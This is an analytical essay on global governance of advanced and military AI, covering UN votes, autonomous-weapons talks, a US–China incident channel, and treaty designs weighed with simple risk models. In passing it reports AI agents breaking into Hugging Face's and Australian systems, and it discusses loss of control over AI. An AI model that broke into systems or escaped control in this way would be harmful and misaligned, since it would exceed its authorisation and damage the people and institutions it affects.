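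Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports a second vote in 2025, on the risks of using AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The committee approved the resolution by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour in the full Assembly and 9 voted against, including France, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

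France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Governments that make their own promises can judge for themselves whether they have kept them. So the disagreement at the UN was probably more about who may judge how nuclear states run their forces than about whether machines should launch missiles.

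Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike, have been going on for more than a decade. They take place under a 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Not all such weapons use AI, but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of experts had agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

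At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats told reporters that some formal sessions had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure (InfoCom, 2026). The conference also failed to agree on a review of how well states were applying the convention, which was a more routine task.

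The talks on autonomous weapons ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The parties asked the experts to "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who campaigns for limits on the technology, complained that states had only agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year" (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

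Nakamitsu is right that the new mandate goes further than a promise of more discussion, because the experts now have to produce a text. But the same parties will have to adopt it in 2028 under the same consensus rule. Under majority voting, treaty negotiations would probably have begun at once. The Red Cross pointed out that 163 states had voted in the First Committee a month earlier to call for negotiations. Some of them may have been willing to support a recommendation but not a treaty, but the majority was very large.

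States that want a ban can negotiate one outside the consensus forum, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Most countries joined at least the mine treaty, but the United States and Russia joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty without them would not bind two of the countries most likely to build such weapons, though it might make the weapons harder to sell and discourage smaller armies from buying them.

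### What each group of states gains

A simple calculation helps explain countries' positions on frontier AI. Suppose that, on a common scale, a leading country would lose 30 in advantage from a limit on the strongest systems and 2,000 from a disaster.

1. The limit is worth accepting only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1.5 percentage points, because 1.5 per cent of 2,000 is 30.
2. A country without frontier AI companies gives up little or nothing, so it gains from almost any reduction in the risk.
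3. Now suppose the limit lowers the chance by 2 points if both leading countries accept it, but by only 1 point if one stays out. A country that accepts alone gains 20 and loses at least 30. If both accept, each gains 40 and loses no more than 30.

The leading countries therefore care most about each other's actions, and whether they would accept a limit depends on how likely they think a disaster is. Trump has called the threat to humanity a "hoax", and on that view a limit has almost no benefit. Someone who agrees with Bengio that the dangers are "real and imminent" could be willing to give up much more for one. This calculation leaves out the benefits of AI that a limit might delay, such as new medicines, and it depends on each side being able to check whether the other is complying.

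The United States has more freedom to act if the UN stays out of AI regulation. Trump told the General Assembly that his country was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay ahead. Any rule from a body with 193 votes would restrict American companies more than most others. The American worry about authoritarian influence also has some basis, since China and Russia also vote there and could press for rules that make censorship or surveillance easier.

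China gains from a larger UN role because it has many allies in the Group of 77 and fewer companies at the frontier of AI. Its proposals stress access and training for developing countries, which require little of it and may win customers for Chinese AI. Delangue, for example, told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. But strict limits on its own companies would hurt China, which may be why it has not joined the call for binding limits.

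European states have fewer leading companies to protect and would suffer from a disaster wherever it began. The EU already has its own AI law, so similar global rules would reduce the disadvantage to its companies. Britain's position is more difficult because it has a strong AI research sector and close ties to Washington. Miliband's promise to use the G20 keeps the United States involved in the discussions.

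Most developing countries want access, training and a say in the rules. Many lack the computers and electricity to use AI at all, so they have less reason to make safety their first demand. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations. But poor countries would probably suffer more than rich ones if an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, judging by how long they waited for vaccines in 2021.

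Russia benefits from civilian AI rules that weaken Western control of the technology, and from a lack of military rules that might limit its own weapons. It has consistently pursued both aims. In 2023 it doubted that the Security Council should discuss AI, and in 2026 it wrote a text that affirmed the UN's central role but excluded military uses.

States' positions on frontier AI fit the claim that national interest matters more than the voting rule. They provide less support for the idea that states profit from volatility. The United States wants to preserve its lead, but nobody has shown that it wants AI accidents.

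### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026, the day after the Council meeting. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. On 25 September the United States announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

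This small-group arrangement includes the two countries whose decisions matter most, and they don't need to agree on wording with 191 other governments. If an AI agent from one of them attacked a power grid in the other, officials could quickly call to ask whether the attack was deliberate, which might prevent a dangerous mistake. Neither the panel nor the dialogue in Geneva is equipped to make such a call.

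The channel leaves out countries that have already had such incidents. Australia would depend on Washington to learn whether another OpenAI agent had entered its systems. For now, the channel is mainly a way to exchange warnings. As announced, it sets no limit on what either participant may build and gives neither a way to inspect the other's laboratories. It might later help them agree on limits and inspections, as early contacts between Washington and Moscow helped with nuclear arms.

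The dialogue also depends heavily on two leaders. American policy on AI at the UN reversed within a year of the 2024 election, and the next president could easily drop the dialogue Trump started. The UN panel is somewhat better protected, since its members' terms run until 11 February 2029, three weeks after Trump's term ends. They will keep publishing reports whether or not the US government approves, provided the UN can pay for the staff and meetings they need.

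## Proposals for governing advanced AI through the UN or outside it

The channel between Washington and Beijing lets officials exchange warnings, and the UN panel can summarise research. Neither can stop a government or company from building an AI system that people may be unable to control. Researchers, think tanks and companies have proposed arrangements that might do so, and most resemble one of four designs.

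| | UN inspection agency | US–China agreement, opened to others later | Network of separate bodies | Plans drafted now for use after a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | A governing board, probably by majority | The United States and China | Each body, under its own rules | Governments, once the crisis has begun |
| Who can block | A state that refuses inspectors, or a permanent member if the case reaches the Security Council | Either of the two | Nobody can block the whole network, but a leading state can ignore any part of it | Any state whose participation the plan needs |
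| What members gain | Access to advanced AI for peaceful uses | Confidence that rivals have stopped, plus security and computing power | Research, common standards, funding and training | A faster response and a say in the rules |
| How members check compliance | Inspections and audits | Tracking chips, inspecting data centres, spying | Mostly through states' and companies' own reports | Existing inspectors and regulators |
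| What happens to states that stay out | They lose access | Sanctions, no chips, and disruption of dangerous projects | Very little | Others may impose rules on them |

None of these designs could easily force a leading state to stop, so a great deal depends on how dangerous its government thinks the technology is.

### How beliefs about risk affect the race

Suppose that a state would gain 10 units from racing to build the strongest AI and lose 100 in an AI disaster. If its government thinks racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, the expected loss is 5, so it races. If it thinks racing adds 15 points, the expected loss is 15, so it stops. The gain and the expected loss are equal at 10 points.

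Suppose the UN votes on whether to ban an advanced AI system. Nearly every government puts the added risk at 15 points, but the one state able to build the system puts it at 5 and expects benefits worth 10. If the vote requires consensus, that state blocks the ban. If it requires only a majority, the ban passes, but the state still expects to gain 5 points by ignoring it, so the others would have to threaten a penalty worth more than 5. If new evidence convinced the state that the risk was 15, it would stop with or without a vote. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, similarly argues that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk.

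Shared evidence would not always stop a state from racing, because the state counts only its own losses. If ten other states would also lose 100 each, the world's expected losses from racing exceed the gains once racing adds about one percentage point of risk. A state that correctly estimated the added risk at five points would still race. The other states would have to pay or pressure it to stop, and a voting rule that helped them act together would then be useful.

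The evidence is also hard to interpret. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from a monitor that draws on news reports, so part of the rise may only reflect more news coverage of AI. Most of the incidents are also weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

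*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The same thing can happen in the example. A state that adds no risk because it stops at 15 points would start racing if a safety technique cut the figure to 8, and would then add 8 points.

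States that fully agree on the risk may still need inspectors. Suppose two rivals both believe that one state racing alone to build advanced AI adds 12 points to the risk, and that a second state joining the race adds only 3 more.

1. If the rival has really stopped, racing costs a state 12 and gains it 10, so it stops too.
2. If the rival is racing in secret, most of the danger is already there. Joining in costs only 3 more and still gains 10, so the state races.
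3. If it is unsure, it races once it thinks there is more than about a 22 per cent chance that the rival is cheating. At that level of suspicion, the expected cost of racing has fallen to 10.

If both states race, each gains 10 but expects to lose 15, so both would have preferred to stop. Verification can prevent this by keeping each side's suspicion of the other low enough. If a state would lose another 5 by falling behind a cheat, it would start racing once it saw about a 14 per cent chance that the other was cheating, so the inspections would have to be more convincing.

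### A UN agency with inspectors

In spring 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The agency would be modeled on the IAEA. Any company or government whose work passed a certain threshold would "need to be subject to an international authority". The agency could inspect and audit the developer's systems, enforce safety standards and restrict the systems' release. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts the proposal, which Guterres quickly supported.

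The NPT gives states access to civilian nuclear technology if they accept inspections, and the IAEA keeps a bank of reactor fuel for members that cannot buy it elsewhere. An AI agency could similarly offer poorer countries computing power, models and money if they followed safety rules. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the nuclear conditions held because Washington and Moscow both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb, so buyers had no other supplier. If the United States set strict conditions for AI today, many countries could turn to China.

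An AI agency would have to do its most important work inside the two leading countries, the United States and China, and neither seems willing to allow this. The NPT, by contrast, does not require the five nuclear powers to open their weapons sites. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits when it can regulate its companies at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI system behaves. Either country could also veto any penalty in the Security Council, and even without the veto, inspectors would need permission to enter.

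Supporters of a UN role reply that any smaller arrangement would lack legitimacy. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led its report, and the contributors included Alibaba and Tencent. They argue that national rules cannot contain a technology that crosses borders, and that developing countries need real representation. They also criticise export controls and "technological blockades", which other designs would use to keep advanced chips from outsiders. A UN agency would probably be the fairest of the four designs, but that gives the US government little reason to admit the agency's inspectors.

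### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Critics of comparing AI with nuclear technology, summarised by Hatz, point out that AI has uses across the economy, that private companies build most of it, and that software is easier to hide and copy than a uranium plant. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas it was clear after August 1945 that an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

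The best argument that AI development could be inspected is that training a frontier system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could therefore track chips as nuclear inspectors track uranium, although better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of ability.

Hatz has a more general reply, which is that the comparison can be useful even where it fails. Knowing why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson, and the radical proposals of 1946 make it easier for people to discuss equally ambitious ones now. She included only works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI, so it is not surprising that she found uses for it. Still, some of the lessons seem sound:

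- Rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.
- Secrecy buys little time. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so a developer that put off safety work until just before it built a very powerful system might find rivals close behind.
- The superpowers backed the NPT only after each had become vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in restraint.

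In the example, the last point means that both leaders must put the risk at more than 10 points. Once they do, an inspection agency could help them keep an agreement, but it could not by itself convince them that the risk is that high.

### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

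An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. With only two members, each could presumably block any change. Other powerful states could join the council later, and the goal would be for every country to join the agreement. Scher and colleagues defend this unequal arrangement by arguing that these two states matter most and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

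The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a company uses to train a system:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system from January 2025 that used about four times the upper limit. Owners of more than 16 top-end chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored buildings. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and would track new ones from the factory.

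A rough calculation shows why such small groups of chips matter to the plan. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. But 160 hidden chips, costing about $5 million, could break the ban in ten weeks. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, which is harder to police because ideas, unlike chips, can't be counted. Scher and colleagues propose interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

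Members would gain security and access to computing power for permitted uses. Outsiders would face sanctions and visa bans and be cut off from chips, and members could disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. A country that had refused to join could therefore face sabotage or an attack, possibly without the Security Council's approval.

The main difficulty is that the United States would give up its lead, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They reply that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and that governments regulate nuclear plants to avoid far smaller risks. In the racing example, where the loss is ten times the gain, a 10 per cent chance is the break-even point, but they think the real loss would be far more than ten times the gain. A government that accepted both the 10 per cent estimate and their view of the loss would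 stop racing, but Trump's government accepts neither.

Inspections could also fall unevenly on the two countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an American company has built a system that can do almost any remote job, the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two countries agree that China may check that American development is moving slowly, and most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because the chips are there. In return for its restraint, China might get older models or a share of the profits. The scenario shows how much the leading country might have to reveal, and why it would probably do so only under a serious threat.

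The actual talks between the US and China are far more modest. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said before Trump's trip to Shenzhen in November 2026 that he wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up direct warnings of serious incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says he thinks both governments must first make their own companies report incidents, then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, said the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations allow.

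Shared testing may be the most valuable item on Bessent's list. If American and Chinese experts ran the same tests and got the same alarming results, their governments would find it harder to dismiss the danger as the other side's propaganda.

### A network of separate bodies

By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment thought the search for a single institution to govern AI had faded. It expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with no central authority. Different bodies would assess the science, set standards, share the benefits of AI and address security threats.

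Several bodies could share the governance of AI, roughly as a scientific panel, a UN convention, separate funds and the G20 already share climate policy. A fund modelled on Gavi, which helps poor countries buy vaccines, could pay for computing power, while a smaller group of states worked on military risks. Each body could choose its own members and voting rule, so one country's objection would not stop work everywhere. Governments could begin with voluntary codes and make some of them binding later.

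The same flexibility lets a state avoid rules it dislikes by joining the bodies that offer benefits, skipping those that impose limits, or setting up a rival body. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges this risk, along with those of gaps and duplication, and cites cyberspace as a warning that great-power disputes can badly fragment such a system. It recommends agreeing on common principles early and keeping China involved where possible.

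Events since 2024 have largely followed the forecast. The UN has its panel and its dialogue, several countries have government institutes that test AI models, and the United States and China have their channel. But no international body is responsible for stopping a company from training a dangerous system. States have set up the bodies that require them to give up little, and there is not much reason to expect a network by itself to produce one that requires more. A network could still provide the shared evidence that any stricter agreement would need.

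### The argument for preparing to act after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think better-designed summits will not break the deadlock, because governments' interests conflict and international bodies cannot enforce rules. Companies also hold most of the information and have far more money than their regulators. Britain, for example, gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years. Public trust in scientific institutions has also fallen, so people disagree even about whose evidence counts.

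In their view, rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. A crisis such as frozen financial markets, a mistaken attack by an autonomous weapon or a loss of control over an AI system could shorten the time for decisions and weaken the usual objections. This opportunity would end as attention moved on. They studied three earlier crises to learn what determines whether a crisis leads to progress.

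| Crisis | What followed | Their explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial crisis of 2007–08 | New bank capital rules and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators | All major economies suffered, experts understood the causes, and central banks could act at once |
| WannaCry, a computer attack in May 2017 | Stronger national cyber defences in Britain, but little international change | Technical experts had authority at home, but no international body had a mandate |
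| COVID-19 | Little or no durable international system for similar threats | Governments argued over the origin, distrusted experts and put their own countries first |

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, the major powers suffer about equally, people trust the relevant experts and a suitable institution already exists. Governments can prepare such institutions in advance, even though they cannot choose what kind of crisis occurs.

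One proposal is to draft treaties now, in modules that negotiators can combine to suit the emergency, with agreed "red lines" that would trigger a response. National AI institutes would get formal emergency powers, and developers would build in ways to shut their systems down. Governments would rehearse crises and keep private lines of communication open. Some of this needs no treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing procedures to a financial crash caused by AI.

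States that did not help draft the agreement might still have to accept it, as developing countries did after 2008. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and acknowledge that even repeated AI disasters could fail to produce sufficient action, as has happened with climate change.

### Do crises produce agreement?

The response to Chernobyl supports their argument. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two IAEA conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. Neither convention required any country to close a reactor, which suggests that a crisis may make states willing to share information long before they agree to halt a dangerous activity.

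The three case studies cannot show that a crisis is necessary, because Wilkinson and colleagues started from crises and looked at what followed, without comparing the results with agreements that states reached in calmer times. Their own example of a ready-made text is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which American officials had drafted years earlier, and no sudden disaster forced governments to adopt it. The amendment is good evidence for having a draft ready, and it suggests that a change in political interests can be enough. Their claim that WannaCry helped clarify what states may not do in cyberspace is also rather weak, since UN experts had worked out the relevant norms by 2015.

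Governments also use crises for purposes other than cooperation. After the attacks of September 2001, states worked together against the financing of terrorism, but the US government also used the fear of another attack to argue for invading Iraq. During COVID-19, governments held back masks and vaccines from other countries. After an AI disaster, a leading state could decide that it needed stronger AI to defend itself. Suppose the disaster raised the state's estimate of the added risk from 5 points to 15, but also raised the gain from racing from 10 to 20. The added risk would still be below the new break-even of 20 points, so the state would keep racing.

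The summer of 2026 was a limited test of the crisis argument. Ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the United States and China announced their incident channel, which VOA links to such incidents. Like the conventions that followed Chernobyl, the channel provides for warnings but sets no limits. The two governments had talked about AI before, so the break-in may only have brought the channel about sooner. American opposition to global rules did not soften. Supporters of the crisis argument can fairly reply that the harm was too small and too unevenly distributed to meet their conditions.

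A larger crisis could come too late for a treaty to help. Governments took five months to agree on the Chernobyl conventions and about two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed to agree on the main bank rules, but the agents at Hugging Face carried out their attack in days. Scher and colleagues fear that AI systems doing their own research could become far more capable than people within months or a few years, and that humanity could not recover from losing control. If that is right, a treaty drafted in advance would help after a warning but not after a catastrophe. Governments therefore most urgently need the parts of the plan that work without negotiation, such as emergency shutdowns and open telephone lines, in place before anything goes wrong.

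### The case against global control

A body that could find nearly every advanced chip and question AI researchers would have enormous power, which officials could use to spy on companies, protect favoured firms or suppress research that embarrassed them. A government that captured the body might keep powerful AI for itself. The economist Bryan Caplan warned in 2008 that tyranny under a world government could last far longer than earlier tyrannies, because no freer country would remain outside to compete with it. An AI agency would have much less power than a world government, but the same worry applies if it controls a technology that armies and economies depend on.

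A halt would also delay AI's benefits, which might include faster medical research, better schooling and higher incomes in poor countries. Suppose a halt deprives a country of 1 unit of benefit a year and lowers by 15 percentage points the chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm. The halt prevents 15 units of expected harm, so it is worthwhile only if it lasts less than 15 years. Scher and colleagues say the halt they propose might last decades. If the danger returned as soon as the halt ended, the gain would be smaller still.

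A mistake by a single authority can also take effect everywhere. If the limit on training proved needlessly low, either member of a two-country council could refuse to raise it, perhaps because the limit hurt its rival more. A permanent division between states that run the system and states that obey it would also draw one of the oldest complaints made about the NPT.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful technology, impose costs on industry, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They argue that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous, and that it also carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule because advanced AI could give its owner unprecedented means of surveillance and repression. This is plausible, since a handful of companies and two governments already control most of the technology. But it does not show that one global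 authority would be safer than several competing centres of power, especially to someone who thinks humans are unlikely to lose control of AI.

The designers of an agreement could reduce the danger by limiting what inspectors can do. An agency could count chips and measure how much computing each training run uses without reading the model weights or seeing what customers ask the models. Separate bodies could set the limits, carry out inspections and judge violations, and the agreement could expire unless its members renewed it. However, inspectors who see less will miss more violations, and an expiry date lets a government wait for the agreement to end.
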